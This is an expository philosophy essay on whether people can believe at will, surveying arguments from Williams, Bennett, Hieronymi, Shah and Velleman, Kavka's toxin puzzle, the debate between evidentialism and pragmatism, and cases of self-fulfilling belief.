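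Whenever a Credamite wills himself to believe something, he immediately forgets having done so. The belief is always one he has already considered and for which he thought there was some evidence. Until then he found the evidence on the other side stronger, but he could sanely have leaned either way, and he wills himself to find this side more probable. The Credamites have paid volunteers to try to acquire beliefs radically at odds with everything else they believed, and the volunteers have always failed, because forgetting would have required rearranging too much of their minds.

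Later, a friend may tell the Credamite what he did. He may refuse to believe the friend. If he accepts the story, he usually loses the belief and then remembers willing it, though occasionally he keeps it because he has since found good evidence for it. So every Credamite knows that he sometimes believes at will, but he never holds a belief that he remembers willing unless he has found other support for it.

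The story defeats the sixth step, that nobody could know she had a power if she had to disown every use of it. It is largely consistent with the third, since a Credamite who learns how he got a belief usually gives it up. Bennett doesn't think Credam is possible. He claims only that nothing in Williams's argument shows that it is impossible, and he seems to be right. Cormick and Edelszten observe that an act the agent has to forget would be weirdly unlike any other voluntary act, but such an act could still be possible. Hieronymi would say that the Credamites only make themselves believe, but they would still hold some of their beliefs for the sake of some benefit.

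Credamites would also be worse off than Bennett suggests. A Credamite knows that he acquired some of his beliefs at will but can't tell which, so he has a reason to trust all of them a little less wherever the evidence is closely balanced. The damage stays small only because he can't will a belief that conflicts with most of what he thinks.

### Williams's second reason and Bennett's search for a better one

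Williams had another reason for thinking belief at will is impossible. People often believe something about their surroundings because it is so and their senses are working. A state that they could produce at will, he says, would lack this regular connection with the environment, and so wouldn't even qualify as one of the machine's B-states. Bennett accepts that beliefs about the world must usually come from perception. But the argument requires that they always do, which would again exclude beliefs produced by hypnosis. The weaker claim does imply that nobody could acquire all or most of her beliefs at will, since there would then be no reason to call them beliefs, but it doesn't rule out a few willed beliefs among many ordinary ones.

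Bennett then looked for an explanation that would apply only to the immediate case, which he had noticed is narrow. There could be people who made themselves confident of fine weather by thinking of it and snapping their fingers, but they would still be using a means. An explanation would have to show why even they couldn't become confident without the snap.

Bennett began from the view that a belief is a disposition. Roughly, a person believes a claim if she is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if the claim were true. Dispositions need a basis. If one lump would dissolve in water and another wouldn't, they must differ in some other way, and a person can make a thing fragile only by changing something else about it, such as its crystal structure. So a person can acquire a belief only if something else about her changes, and Bennett thought for a time that an inducement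 to believe would have to work by getting her to bring about that other change.

Five of Bennett's friends independently found the mistake in his explanation. An arm also has to go up at some exact speed and angle that the person doesn't choose, so his reasoning would imply that people can't raise their arms at will, which they can. Three of the friends added that even if a belief must have some basis in the brain, the believer needn't know this, let alone try to change that basis as a means of acquiring the belief. Bennett gave up the explanation and called his paper an account of a failure.

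Bennett did find one clue, which is that desires seem to resist inducement in the same way. Offering someone a reward for raising an arm makes them want to raise it, but offering a reward for *wanting* to raise it does not, except indirectly. Bennett expected the two inabilities to have similar explanations. If they do, belief's aim at truth can't fully explain why people can't believe at will, because desires don't aim at truth.

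### The gap between before and after

Dion Scott-Kakures (1994) tried to show that no intention could guide a person all the way to a new belief. Yamada analyses his argument as depending on two constraints. A person can intend to believe something only while her outlook doesn't support believing it, since otherwise she would already believe it, and she can believe it only once her outlook does support it. But for an action to be intentional, the intention has to guide it until it is complete. Here the intention would have to end before the belief could begin, so nothing would guide the change in between.

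The second constraint is close to Winters's thesis. Dana Radcliffe (1997) attacked the first, arguing that someone can intend to acquire a belief without thinking it unjustified. Yamada finds an example in Ryan's recollection of the morning of September 11, 2001. Ryan was listening to the radio and at first believed that a plane had hit the World Trade Center by accident. After planes hit the second tower and the Pentagon, she decided that she had better face reality and stop believing it was an accident, and she immediately did. By then her outlook already supported the belief she was deciding to adopt.

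Scott-Kakures had expected such cases and replied that to think the evidence overwhelming is already to believe the claim. Yamada answers that these are two different thoughts, because a claim can be true when there is no evidence for it. That is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone can have the first thought without the second for more than a moment. In any case, Ryan was giving in to the evidence. If she had wanted to go on believing in an accident because it was less frightening, the gap would have been a real obstacle. Radcliffe's objection is most serious when the evidence neither supports nor counts against a belief, as in the Credamites' cases.

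Yamada accepts that an intention can't guide belief but explains this differently. A marksman aiming at someone keeps adjusting his rifle in whatever way will help him hit that person, whereas someone who fires into a crowd may hope to hit the same person but isn't aiming at him. Yamada proposes that people form beliefs the way the marksman shoots, responding to whatever bears on truth. A decision to believe might start the process, as it perhaps did in Ryan's case, but it wouldn't control the process the way an intention controls an action.

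### Buckareff's repair

Buckareff concedes that Williams's argument fails and offers another that doesn't depend on what the believer knows about her powers. It relies on a feature of belief that philosophers call transparency, which means that a person who asks herself whether to believe a claim settles the question by asking whether it is true. Suppose that she considers only the advantages of believing the claim and forms an intention to believe it now. If somebody then asks her whether it is true, she has no answer, because she hasn't been thinking about that. Since she can't say that it is true, she doesn't yet believe it, and she can only try to bring the belief about indirectly.

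He considers two ways she might succeed. Some evidence might suddenly strike her, but then she wouldn't be believing for practical reasons alone. Or a third party who had learned of her intention might tamper with her mind to produce the belief, but then the belief would be something that happened to her. Winters's distinction between acquiring a belief and keeping it doesn't affect this argument, since on Buckareff's account the person never acquires the belief.

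Buckareff's conclusion is narrower than Williams's. He says he has excluded only conscious belief for practical reasons alone, and that believing for a mixture of practical and evidential reasons might still be possible. But his argument relies heavily on the premise that nobody can consciously come to believe something on practical grounds alone, which is nearly the conclusion itself. He writes that when a person finds no evidence for a belief she already has, keeping it becomes "impossible (or at least very difficult)", but if keeping it is only very difficult, the concept of belief does not rule it out.

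Eric Funkhouser, another of Williams's critics, argued in 2003 that some people consciously disregard the demand for evidence when they believe something. He describes a series of increasingly strong cases and concludes that willing a belief directly would be no more irrational than what these people already do. A gambler might say, for instance, that he has no reason to expect a win tonight but believes he will win. Buckareff would probably reply that the gambler secretly counts his hunch as evidence, and in many cases that must be so. But this reply can't cover every case unless it is already certain that belief requires apparent evidence. If even one such gambler describes himself accurately, Winters's thesis and Williams's are both false. His case would remove the usual reason for calling belief at will inconceivable, though it would not show that people can believe at will, since he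 never chose to be confident.

### What depends on the outcome

If the inability to believe at will follows from what belief is, every possible believer has it. If it is a fact about human psychology, as Booth argued, other minds might lack it. The arguments so far better support the second view when it comes to acquiring a belief immediately, though Winters and Buckareff make a fair case that a clear-headed believer couldn't regard a belief as based only on its advantages.

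A successful conceptual argument would also guarantee less than it seems to. If what was advantageous to a creature directly shaped the internal states it used to find food and avoid predators, Williams might be entitled to say that those states weren't beliefs. But the creature would still act on them, and it would still fail to avoid predators. To be safe, it would need something in its makeup, rather than a definition of belief, that kept advantages from shaping those states.

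Bennett came close to conceding the point. He considers the objection that someone's brain might work in such a way that wanting to believe a thing immediately caused her to believe it. He agrees that this is conceivable but denies that it would count as believing voluntarily. A person can also wish that her arm would rise by itself, and if it did, she wouldn't have raised it voluntarily. He may be right about the word "voluntarily", but nothing would stop a person with such a brain from acquiring a belief because it would benefit her. Bennett thought that if anything ruled out such a person, it was biology, not logic.

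## Whether a payoff can be a reason for a belief

Pamela Hieronymi accepts that Bennett's Credamites defeat Williams's argument, but she thinks a better argument shows that nobody could believe at will. In *Controlling Attitudes* (2004), she asks what it is to believe something for a reason. Her argument doesn't depend on what believers know or remember about their own powers.

On her account, a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. For example, the fact that the butler wanted revenge bears on whether he is the murderer. Suppose that a witness's life depends on her testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and that she is a terrible liar, so believing in his innocence could save her. The danger she is in bears on a different question, whether it would be good for her to believe that he is innocent, and not on whether he is innocent.

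For Hieronymi, to believe a claim is to have settled whether it is true. Others can then ask the believer what shows that it is true and how it fits with her other beliefs, whereas someone who only supposes it for the sake of argument doesn't have to answer such questions. If the witness finds her danger a completely convincing reason, she has settled that the belief would be good to have. She may now have a belief about the belief, or an intention to acquire it. But she hasn't settled whether the butler is innocent, so she doesn't believe that he is. To believe it because of the danger, she would have to settle whether he is innocent using a consideration that she doesn't think settles it. Hieronymi finds it hard to make sense of asking why people can't do this, and compares it to asking why nobody can subtract two by adding one.

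The same fact can bear both on whether a claim is true and on whether believing it would be beneficial. A student with an exam on Wednesday notices that today is Friday. She has plenty of time to study, which is evidence that she will do well. She also has a weekend ahead, which she would enjoy more if she believed that she would do well. Occasionally a payoff is itself evidence. An employer hiring someone to run an advertising campaign might notice that believing a certain candidate was the best would make him feel younger and sexier. Normally this would have no bearing on her abilities. But if she herself made him want to believe it, that suggests she is good at advertising. The payoff then gives him evidence for the belief, as Bennett's threat to kick his friend's shins did for the friend.

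### Settling a question and managing a mind

Hieronymi distinguishes two kinds of control that people have over their beliefs, the first of which she calls evaluative control. Someone who thinks the drive to the airport takes forty-five minutes learns that she must leave at rush hour and concludes that it will take longer. She doesn't have to do anything further to believe this, because reaching the conclusion was changing the belief. Deciding to act, by contrast, doesn't complete the action. A person who changes her mind about which shoes to wear still has the old ones on, and a person who decides to raise her arm may find that it has gone numb.

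Managerial control is the kind people have over cars and coffee cups, and they can exercise it over their own minds too. Suppose someone can't sleep because she is worried about whether her friends got home through a storm. She wants to believe they did, so she phones them. Her wish to sleep is a reason to call, but only what she then hears can settle whether her friends are safe. All indirect routes to belief, including Pascal's, use managerial control. Hieronymi doesn't rule out a pill that would produce a belief without evidence, but taking it would also be managing one's mind.

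She describes the Credamites as managing their minds in a single step. To show that they do no more than this, she imagines a Credamite whose power fails, so that he decides to believe something and nothing happens. We could ask him why he wanted the belief, but it would make no sense to ask why he thinks the claim is true, since he doesn't. But if someone decides to make soup, we can ask her whether it is worth a dirty pot even if she never reaches the stove, because deciding to do something commits a person to every part of it. The Credamite's decision didn't commit him to the truth of the claim, so believing it was not part of what he decided to do and would only have been a result of it.

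*In Search of Doxastic Involuntarism* compares this with promising. Someone who decides to promise a friend help with moving house becomes committed to helping only when she makes the promise, and this delay doesn't stop her from promising intentionally. Why, then, should a similar delay stop anyone from forming a belief intentionally? Hieronymi could answer that promising is an action, the obligation to help is its result, and a belief corresponds to the obligation. I think this answer works, but it makes the disagreement largely about whether "forming a belief" names the action or the result.

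The argument shows that nobody can reason directly from the payoff of a belief to the belief, but it doesn't show that a payoff can't cause one. Hieronymi allows that a person facing a frightening enough threat might just find herself holding the belief that would avert it. She denies only that this would be believing at will, because the person would be passive. Bennett said much the same about a brain in which wanting a belief immediately caused it.

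### Transparency

Nishi Shah made transparency, the feature of belief that Buckareff's argument relied on, central to the debate. A juror who asks herself "Should I believe this witness?" is at once asking whether the witness is telling the truth. The question of whether to go to a party doesn't turn into another question in this way, and anything that counts for or against going, such as the food, can help answer it.

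Shah and David Velleman explain this by arguing that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct only if it is true. They also argue that to deliberate about whether to do something is to reason towards a result that meets the standards for results of that kind. Anyone deliberating about whether to believe a claim is therefore trying to believe it only if it is true, so while she deliberates, only what she thinks bears on its truth can influence her. Shah adds that anyone who fully has the concept of belief is disposed to reason this way when applying it to her own thinking.

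Hieronymi thinks this explains something that doesn't happen. People can ask whether to believe a claim and mean only whether believing it would be useful. Pascal's reader asks this, answers yes, and finds that he still doesn't believe. We need to explain why his answer has no effect on whether he believes in God, and it is enough to say that believing something is thinking it true. Hieronymi also doubts that having the concept of belief brings with it a disposition to consider only evidence. A Credamite might understand what belief is by noticing that most believers have this disposition, without having it himself. If so, a person's inability to believe for a payoff would again be only a fact about their psychology.

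Vermaire accepts Shah and Velleman's argument but thinks its conclusion is trivial. He borrows a case from the philosopher Susanna Rinard in which a mining team is trapped in a cave, and a rich eccentric will have them rescued if and only if one of them believes that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. Suppose one miner tells the others that she would love to believe this, but that *deliberation* allows her to consider only evidence. They would tell her to stop deliberating and try some other kind of thinking. The complaint is fair, because Shah and Velleman's result depends on how one defines "deliberation". It has less force against Hieronymi's argument, because the rescue has no bearing on the number of stars, whatever the miner calls her thinking. She could still try to lower her standards of evidence until a belief about the stars seemed reasonable, but then she would be managing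 her mind.

### Setiya's objection

Kieran Setiya objects that if Hieronymi's argument were sound, nobody could even intend to form a belief. He thinks people clearly can. For example, someone might intend to form a certain belief next month without having thought about how.

Hieronymi accepts the consequence and denies that it is absurd. A person can intend to investigate a question, to think it over, or to cause herself to believe a certain answer, but she can't intend to conclude that the answer is true, as if concluding were one more thing to do. This seems right, because someone who planned to conclude on Tuesday that a suspect was guilty would either have reached that conclusion already or be planning to talk herself into it.

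Setiya agrees that believing at will is impossible but gives a different argument, with two premises. The first is that nobody can be confident of something while believing that the confidence is unjustified. The second is that someone who does something intentionally believes she is doing it, or at least taking steps towards it. If a person intentionally became confident of a claim regardless of its truth, she would know she was doing so. Unless she was confused, she would conclude that her confidence was unjustified, and then she couldn't be confident.

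Hieronymi rejects both premises. A woman having an affair may be convinced that her lover will leave his wife while fully aware that she has no grounds for thinking so. People also do things on purpose without admitting it to themselves, as when a man flirts with his subordinates and sincerely denies it. The woman resembles Funkhouser's gambler, and both cases count against the idea that recognising that a belief is groundless is enough to end it. But neither person chose the belief for its payoff, so these cases don't count against Hieronymi's own argument.

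Hieronymi applies the same reasoning to intentions. An intention also settles a question, namely whether to do something, so nobody can form one just because it would be good to have. In one of her examples, a man doesn't want to marry, and this distresses his partner. He would happily intend to marry if that would comfort her, and he even has a way to make sure the wedding never takes place. But he can't form the intention as long as he doesn't think her distress is reason enough to marry.

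Many philosophers would take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. Shepherd says in *Intending, believing, and supposing at will* that most philosophers of action think people can form intentions at will, and deciding what to do does seem the plainest use of the will. But most of them have in mind a different power from the one Hieronymi denies. Shepherd's defence starts from situations in which time is short and several options are about equally good, so a person who couldn't just pick one would be stuck. Hieronymi denies that people can intend to do something when their only reason is the benefit of having the intention. She can accept that they can pick in Shepherd's cases, because there is some reason to *do* each of the options.

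### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka described such a case in 1983, and *Kavka's toxin puzzle* (Somers, 2010) reproduces it. An eccentric billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to keep the money.

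Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. You will have a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it. You know this at midnight, so it seems that you can't intend to drink it. Kavka's rules also forbid tricks such as betting a friend that you will drink, which would give you a reason to go through with it.

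Hieronymi explains the puzzle by the timing of the payment. The money would make the intention good to have, but because it is paid before the drinking, it doesn't count in favour of drinking. She compares two simpler offers. If someone in a bar offers you five dollars to intend to down some whiskey, you can win the money by deciding to drink it, because you then have the intention. If he offers five dollars for intending to jump from a second-storey window, you can't win, because five dollars is a reason to jump but far too weak a one. In the toxin case, the money would easily outweigh the illness if it counted at all. The window and toxin cases differ in the same way as Ryan's driver and Feldman. The driver's reasons against killing outweigh any bribe, while for Feldman a bribe has no weight in whether he believes that it is snowing.

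John Broome's variation on the puzzle, which replaces the toxin with a glass of water, is harder for her. Most people would expect to win this time, but the money is no more a reason to drink the water tomorrow than it was to drink the toxin. Hieronymi suggests that people can decide to do harmless things on a whim. But she admits that the more she thinks about it, the less sure she is that she could win, because she would know that the slightest reason not to drink would change her mind.

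Conor McHugh reads the original puzzle much as she does, but Shepherd thinks this is a mistake and cites two counterexamples. In Alfred Mele's example, Harry can win a million dollars by forming either an intention to spend a week in Hawaii or an intention never to go there. He knows that he will get the money either way, so he asks himself which intention he would rather have. In Randolph Clarke's example, Ann keeps getting distracted by wondering whether to attend a meeting that afternoon. She judges that intending to attend would most effectively put the question out of her mind, so she forms that intention.

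Harry's case is weak, because the money gives him a reason to make up his mind but not to favour either answer. Ann's is better, because her peace of mind comes before the meeting, just as the million dollars comes before the toxin, and it still seems to help her decide. But she also wants to hear what people will say at the meeting, so she already has a reason to go. If Clarke describes her correctly, the benefit of an intention can be decisive when the action is already reasonable, but it doesn't follow that a benefit could produce an intention to do something pointless and painful.

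If the parallel between belief and intention holds, it helps explain Bennett's observation that it is hard to bribe people into desires, as it is with beliefs. On Hieronymi's view, belief's connection with truth matters only because it determines which question a belief settles. Resentment, trust and pride also express a view of their objects, and a person can't adopt them just because they would be convenient. She can only take steps to bring them about, and the same is true of intentions. A government might see that intending to retaliate would deter an attack, yet see no point in retaliating once the attack had come. It could rig its own bombs to explode at home unless it launched them, which would give it a reason to retaliate.

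### The case for practical reasons

None of this shows that payoffs aren't reasons for belief. Hieronymi is willing to call them reasons, of what philosophers call "the wrong kind". Philosophers disagree about whether payoffs are reasons for belief, and Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, in *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons*, call the two main sides evidentialism and pragmatism. Evidentialists hold that only evidential reasons are reasons for belief. On their view, a payoff is at most a reason to *act* in ways that would bring the belief about, such as taking a drug. Pragmatists hold that a payoff can be a reason for the belief itself.

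Rinard is a pragmatist, and her example of the trapped miners shows why the view is attractive. Believing that the number of stars is even would save several lives, and it is hard to see what could outweigh that. An evidentialist has to say that the miner has no reason to believe it, although she has an excellent reason to make herself believe it. Pragmatists can reply that people don't draw this distinction elsewhere. If someone's train leaves at noon, she has a reason to be at the station by noon, and nobody insists that she only has a reason to *get herself* there. Rinard thinks that questions about what to believe should be treated like questions about what to do.

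The obvious objection is that evidence matters to what people should believe in a way that money doesn't. Barry Maguire and Jack Woods answer it by comparing the standards of evidence to the rules of a game. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, but a father playing against his small daughter may have good reason to make a bad move. In the same way, a belief can be bad by the standards of evidence and still be one that a person should hold.

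A payoff can conflict with the evidence even if evidentialists classify it as a reason to *acquire* a belief rather than a reason for the belief itself. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper describe an experienced fisherman, Dr. Fisch, who has good evidence that the herring will come early this year. A billionaire offers him $1,000,000 to believe that they will come late. Dr. Fisch can't both acquire that belief and follow his evidence, so he still has to decide whether the money or the evidence matters more.

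It isn't obvious how a person could compare a payoff with evidence as reasons for a belief. Someone with equally good reasons to spend her money on ice cream and to save it may do either, but if she has equally good evidence for and against a claim, she may not believe whichever she likes and should suspend judgment. Selim Berker concludes from differences like this that the two sorts of reason, like oil and water, don't mix. Evidence can also be conclusive, so that more of it would add nothing, whereas there seems to be no limit to how good a payoff can be.

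Steglich-Petersen and Skipper propose that evidence matters to belief only because people have reason to want the truth. Theories that score beliefs by their expected accuracy also treat truth as a goal. On their proposal, if someone has no reason to care whether the number of herring in the Pacific is odd or even, evidence about it gives her no reason to form a belief, though she still shouldn't form one without evidence. If this is right, Dr. Fisch is weighing one goal against another, as people do whenever their goals conflict. The proposal gives up part of the evidentialist position, since it makes the strength of an evidential reason depend partly on how much there is to gain from knowing the truth.

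### What people ought to believe and what they can

Whether a payoff can justify a belief is a separate question from whether a person can believe something because of the payoff. Hieronymi's argument is an answer only to the second. If the miner in the cave became a pragmatist, she would be sure that she ought to believe the number of stars is even, but she would have no more idea than before whether it is even.

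The principle that "ought" implies "can" connects the two questions. Alston used it to argue that people have no duties to believe. An evidentialist can argue similarly that if the miner can't believe that the number is even, it is false that she ought to, however many lives depend on it. And if even that payoff can't create an obligation to believe, presumably none can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests that the view that there are practical reasons to believe seems to require people to have some voluntary control over their beliefs.

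But "some measure" may not be much. A person who has promised to give a speech in French next summer ought to give it, even if she speaks no French and can't start just by deciding to, because she can take lessons. So the principle requires only that a person be able to get the belief somehow, and pragmatists can accept that nobody believes at will. The principle is also about what people ought to do, and people can have reasons they can't act on. A prisoner has a reason to be at his daughter's wedding even if he can't get out. To rule out practical reasons altogether, an evidentialist would need the stronger premise that something is a reason for a belief only if a person could believe directly because of it, which is roughly what pragmatists deny.

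The principle also raises a difficulty for evidentialists. A person's knowledge logically implies far more claims than she could ever consider, and in that sense she has decisive evidence for all of them. If she ought to believe whatever she has decisive evidence for, she ought to believe all of these claims, which is impossible. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper conclude that adequate evidence makes a belief permissible, and that a person has a positive reason to form it only if having a view on the subject has some value.

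For a pragmatist, then, what people ought to believe depends partly on the methods they have for changing their minds. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper suggest that Dr. Fisch might know a competent hypnotist. Without the hypnotist, he may have no way to believe that the herring will come late, and so no obligation to believe it. If the hypnotist could make him believe it, and the million dollars outweighs whatever he would lose by being wrong, a pragmatist should say that he ought to believe it.

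## Cases in which believing at will may be possible

Voluntarists can concede that neither Dr. Fisch nor the trapped miner could believe for the reward. Their view is more plausible when a person has fairly good evidence that still leaves her free to doubt, or when believing something makes it true.

### Evidence that leaves room for doubt

Carl Ginet gives several examples besides the driver who, fifty miles from home, decides to believe that he locked the front door. In one, a prosecutor has hinted that a witness who could clear the defendant is lying, but a juror decides to believe the witness and votes to acquit. In another, a poker player decides to believe that her opponent is bluffing. In a third, which Rosell quotes, Sue has asked Sam to bring home a book that she needs for a lecture the next day. He sometimes forgets such things, but ringing him would interrupt his work and wondering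 about it would make her anxious all day, so she decides to believe that he will remember.

For Ginet, deciding to believe something is part of deciding how to act. The driver who carries on stakes something on the door being locked, because carrying on is his best option only if it is locked. A gambler can also stake something on an outcome without believing it will happen, so Ginet adds that the driver dismisses the possibility that the door is unlocked and gives no thought to what he would do if it were.

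Rosell finds it unclear what this dismissive attitude is, and so how the driver differs from a gambler who would merely be surprised to lose. He, Alston, Buckareff and others reply that such people only accept a claim rather than believe it. This reply fits Sue well. Putting the worry out of her mind would spare her an anxious day even if she became no more confident in Sam. If a colleague asked how likely he was to remember, she would presumably give the same answer as before. Ginet's juror doesn't need the belief either. An unresolved doubt is enough to acquit, so he could vote the same way while suspending judgment about the witness.

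Sue and the driver both have practical motives for their decisions. In *Voluntary Belief on a Reasonable Basis*, Nickel (2010) looks for cases of voluntary belief without such motives. In one case, someone has lived for three years near train tracks that seem to be out of use. One morning she hears a whistle and feels the vibration of a locomotive. She can reasonably either conclude that a train is nearby or suspend judgment and go to look. Similarly, if a serious and sincere roommate reports a three-foot lizard in the driveway, one can believe him or ask for more evidence.

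Nickel calls the evidence in these cases adequate but not conclusive. It would settle the question under normal conditions, but the person can't tell whether conditions are normal. For instance, a birdwatcher may have a good view of what looks like an American goldfinch but also have some reason to think that a similar bird has strayed into the area. He can reasonably either believe that it is a goldfinch or suspend judgment. Nickel considers the belief voluntary because the birdwatcher has alternatives, responds to reasons, and can express his character in his response. Whether someone believes the roommate, for example, can depend on how trusting or wary they are.

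This gives people some freedom, but mostly the freedom to respond in character. As Nickel points out, a wary man doesn't think about his own wariness and conclude that he should suspend judgment. If two people respond differently to the same evidence, something other than the evidence must explain the difference, but their temperaments may be enough. Nickel also sets payoffs aside because he wants to show that belief can be voluntary without them.

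### The blurred road sign

Blake Roeber's cases leave more room for a decision. In one described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person walks towards a road sign. From far away the sign is a blur, so she should suspend judgment about what it says, but from two feet away she should believe that it says "Exit 15". Her evidence improves gradually as she approaches, so Roeber thinks that at some distance it supports belief and suspension equally well, and either would be reasonable.

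Feldman's failure to believe that it was snowing in Rochester doesn't count against this, because his evidence was evenly balanced, and most epistemologists think that someone in that position should suspend judgment. At the distance Roeber describes, the walker has much better evidence that the sign says "Exit 15" than that it doesn't. She has to choose between believing that it says this and waiting for a better look.

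In *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, Roeber imagines that he and a friend have heard all the evidence against Jones, who is on trial for murder. The friend thinks that she did it and Roeber isn't sure, but they agree that both attitudes are reasonable. Roeber doesn't feel compelled to believe that she is guilty or to go on suspending judgment. Because he is intellectually courageous, he decides to believe that she is guilty, and he thinks to himself that Jones did it, intending this as the correct answer to the question of whether she did. He has then judged at will that Jones is guilty. If a judgment is itself a belief, he has also believed it at will.

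Shah and Velleman would deny that a judgment is a belief, because they think it is a mental act that normally, but not always, causes one. On their view, Roeber has only done something that might lead him to believe that Jones is guilty, which is still indirect control. Roeber answers that it is hard to see how someone could judge that Jones did it without believing it, at least while making the judgment. He also denies that he has merely accepted her guilt, since he isn't treating it as true while thinking that she may be innocent.

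That denial is implausible. He has learned nothing new, and he still knows that the evidence leaves room for doubt. If he was 90% confident before he made up his mind, he should presumably be 90% confident afterwards. He seems to have decided to stop treating the question as open. Whether this gives him a new belief depends on what belief involves besides confidence.

Kurt Sylvan argues that evidence can't leave people with the kind of choice that voluntarists need. Roeber replies that a person only has to *think* her evidence leaves her a choice. If she is wrong, the belief she chooses may be irrational, but she will still have chosen it. Sylvan's argument is a bigger problem for Nickel, whose account requires that both responses really are reasonable.

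### Letting a payoff tip the balance

Roeber's courage tips him towards belief, and it isn't obvious why money couldn't do the same. Conor McHugh thinks considerations other than evidence can move people to believe something when the evidence allows belief but doesn't compel it. Hieronymi would object that a reward has no bearing on whether Jones is guilty. But someone who accepts Roeber's account could answer that the trial evidence bears on her guilt, and that the reward only affects whether Roeber stops at that evidence or holds out for more. Buckareff's argument excluded only belief for practical reasons alone, so it leaves room for this mixture of evidence and practical reasons.

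If people could choose between believing and suspending judgment based on what they would gain, whenever both were reasonable, they would end up with a skewed picture of the world. Suppose a woman hears a hundred pieces of good news and a hundred pieces of bad news, each 90% likely to be true, and thinks she could reasonably either believe each one or suspend judgment. She believes the good news, because that is pleasant, and suspends judgment about the bad. Each belief is reasonable taken by itself, and about ninety are true. But about ninety pieces of the bad news are also true, and she believes none of them.

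On Roeber's account, a person only has to think that her evidence leaves her a choice to be able to believe at will. So if wishful thinking can make poor evidence look adequate to her, it will also let her choose to believe more things for comfort.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

In his answer to Williams, Rik Peels avoids this problem by using beliefs that can't turn out false. Cormick and Edelszten describe his main example, in which a scientist called Dr. Transparent can read minds perfectly. He promises a visitor $10 if she comes to believe, within a minute, that he will give her $10. If she believes that he won't, or has no view, she doesn't get the money. She therefore knows in advance that whichever of the two beliefs she forms will be true.

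Williams's argument requires that someone who believes at will could acquire the belief whether or not it is true. The visitor can't, because having her belief makes it true. Unlike a Credamite, she also doesn't have to forget how she acquired it. If she remembers forming the belief in order to get $10, she has excellent evidence that the $10 is coming.

Peels denies that this is another version of Feldman's light switch, because the visitor's evidence stays the same until she believes. Velleman had defended the same possibility in 1989. He asked why rules meant to help people reach the truth should forbid them to form a belief that would be true.

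### Alice and the display

Reisner (2013), in *Leaps of Knowledge*, describes a game in which a payoff might decide between two true beliefs. Alice is connected to a flawless mind-reading machine and must predict what number a display will show in twenty seconds. She knows the rules. If she believes the number will be *n*, the display will show *n*/2 + 1 when *n* is 0 or more, and *n*/2 − 1 when *n* is negative. If she changes her mind, the twenty seconds start again. If she has no belief about the number, the display will show 16.

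Suppose she believes the number will be 10. She knows the display will then show 10/2 + 1 = 6, so she expects 6 instead. But expecting 6 will make the display show 4, and expecting 4 will make it show 3. The next numbers are 2.5, 2.25 and so on. Each time she changes her mind, she halves her distance from 2, so she gets closer to 2 but never reaches it. Having no belief won't help either, because she knows the display will then show 16, and expecting 16 will make it show 9.

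Alice can keep a belief only if the display will show the number she expects. If she expects a number *n* that is 0 or more, the display will show *n*/2 + 1, which equals *n* only when *n* = 2. If *n* is negative, the display will show *n*/2 − 1, which equals *n* only when *n* = −2. If she begins by expecting −10, her expectation will move through −6, −4 and −3 towards −2. She will know that any belief other than 2 or −2 is false.

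She still has no evidence for either number. She knows that if she believes the number will be 2, it will be 2, but this isn't evidence that she *will* believe it, and the same is true of −2. Reisner thinks that if there were only one stable number, some automatic tendency might lead her to it, such as a disposition to form any belief that she knows would make itself true. With two stable numbers, a tendency like that couldn't select one. Alice is like Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical example that starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Reisner thinks the most plausible remedy is an ability to choose what to believe. A mental mechanism that picked at random would also work, but he considers this ad hoc.

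Reisner then offers Alice a prize for believing that the number will be −2. Her evidence still doesn't favour either number, but if she can choose between the two beliefs at all, she will probably choose −2 and win the prize. If the prize were for believing that the number will be positive, she would choose 2. A prize for believing that the number will be 10 would be no use to her, because she knows that believing it would make the number 6.

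Here the payoff determines what Alice believes, but her belief is still accurate because the display changes to match whichever belief she adopts. Whoever offers the prize can influence which number appears, but can't get her to believe something false.

Reisner assumes for the sake of argument that people can believe at will, and shows that a limited form of this ability would be useful even to someone who cared only about truth. He would limit it to cases where the evidence doesn't settle what to believe, the person knows that her belief would cause itself to be true, and she has more than one such belief to choose from. The causal condition excludes beliefs that are only accurate predictions. For example, a man who predicts his own behaviour perfectly will drop an anvil on his foot if he believes he will. But his belief only reflects what he was going to do anyway, so it gives him no reason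 to believe that he will drop the anvil.

The limits also exclude someone who badly needs to believe at will. Robert learns from his doctor that he has a rare illness. Patients who believe they will recover always do, because they believe it, and the others never do. Robert had never heard of the illness, so he has no view about his recovery, and he knows that patients with no view don't recover. This is strong evidence that he won't recover, and once he believes that he won't, he has even more. Believing that he will recover would also make that belief true and save his life, but he would have to adopt it against his evidence. Reisner leaves open whether anyone could do that directly. If not, Robert would need an indirect method, such as hypnosis.

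Dr. Transparent's visitor begins in much the same position. As long as she has no view about the $10, she can expect not to receive it. By Reisner's standard, she therefore has evidence against the belief she wants to hold, and her two options are less evenly balanced than Alice's.

### Whether the beliefs could be formed

In *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, Antill (2016) argues that people couldn't use this freedom even if whatever they chose to believe would be true. In his main example, a millionaire offers a woman a million dollars if she believes that she will be a millionaire. On Velleman's view, she may believe whichever answer she prefers. Antill replies that showing that a belief would be true if she held it is different from showing that what she would believe is true. Normally nobody can do one without the other. An astronomer, for example, can show that it would be true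 to believe that the solar system has eight planets only by showing that it has eight planets. But the offer guarantees the woman a true belief whichever answer she believes, and it can't be proof both that she will be a millionaire and that she won't.

The distinction is sound, but it refutes Velleman and Peels only if a person needs a reason to think a claim is true before she can believe it. Cormick and Edelszten point out that Peels can reject this requirement. On his view, the visitor only needs to know that each belief would be true if she held it.

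Antill thinks that the woman should believe she will be a millionaire, but for a different sort of reason. Because the outcome depends on what she believes, she can decide what will be true instead of trying to discover it, much as people do when they decide how to act. She then has what Antill calls an optimistic reason, which is that being a millionaire would be good. This reason shows something good about what she believes and not just about her believing it. He still denies that anyone can believe for a merely practical reason.

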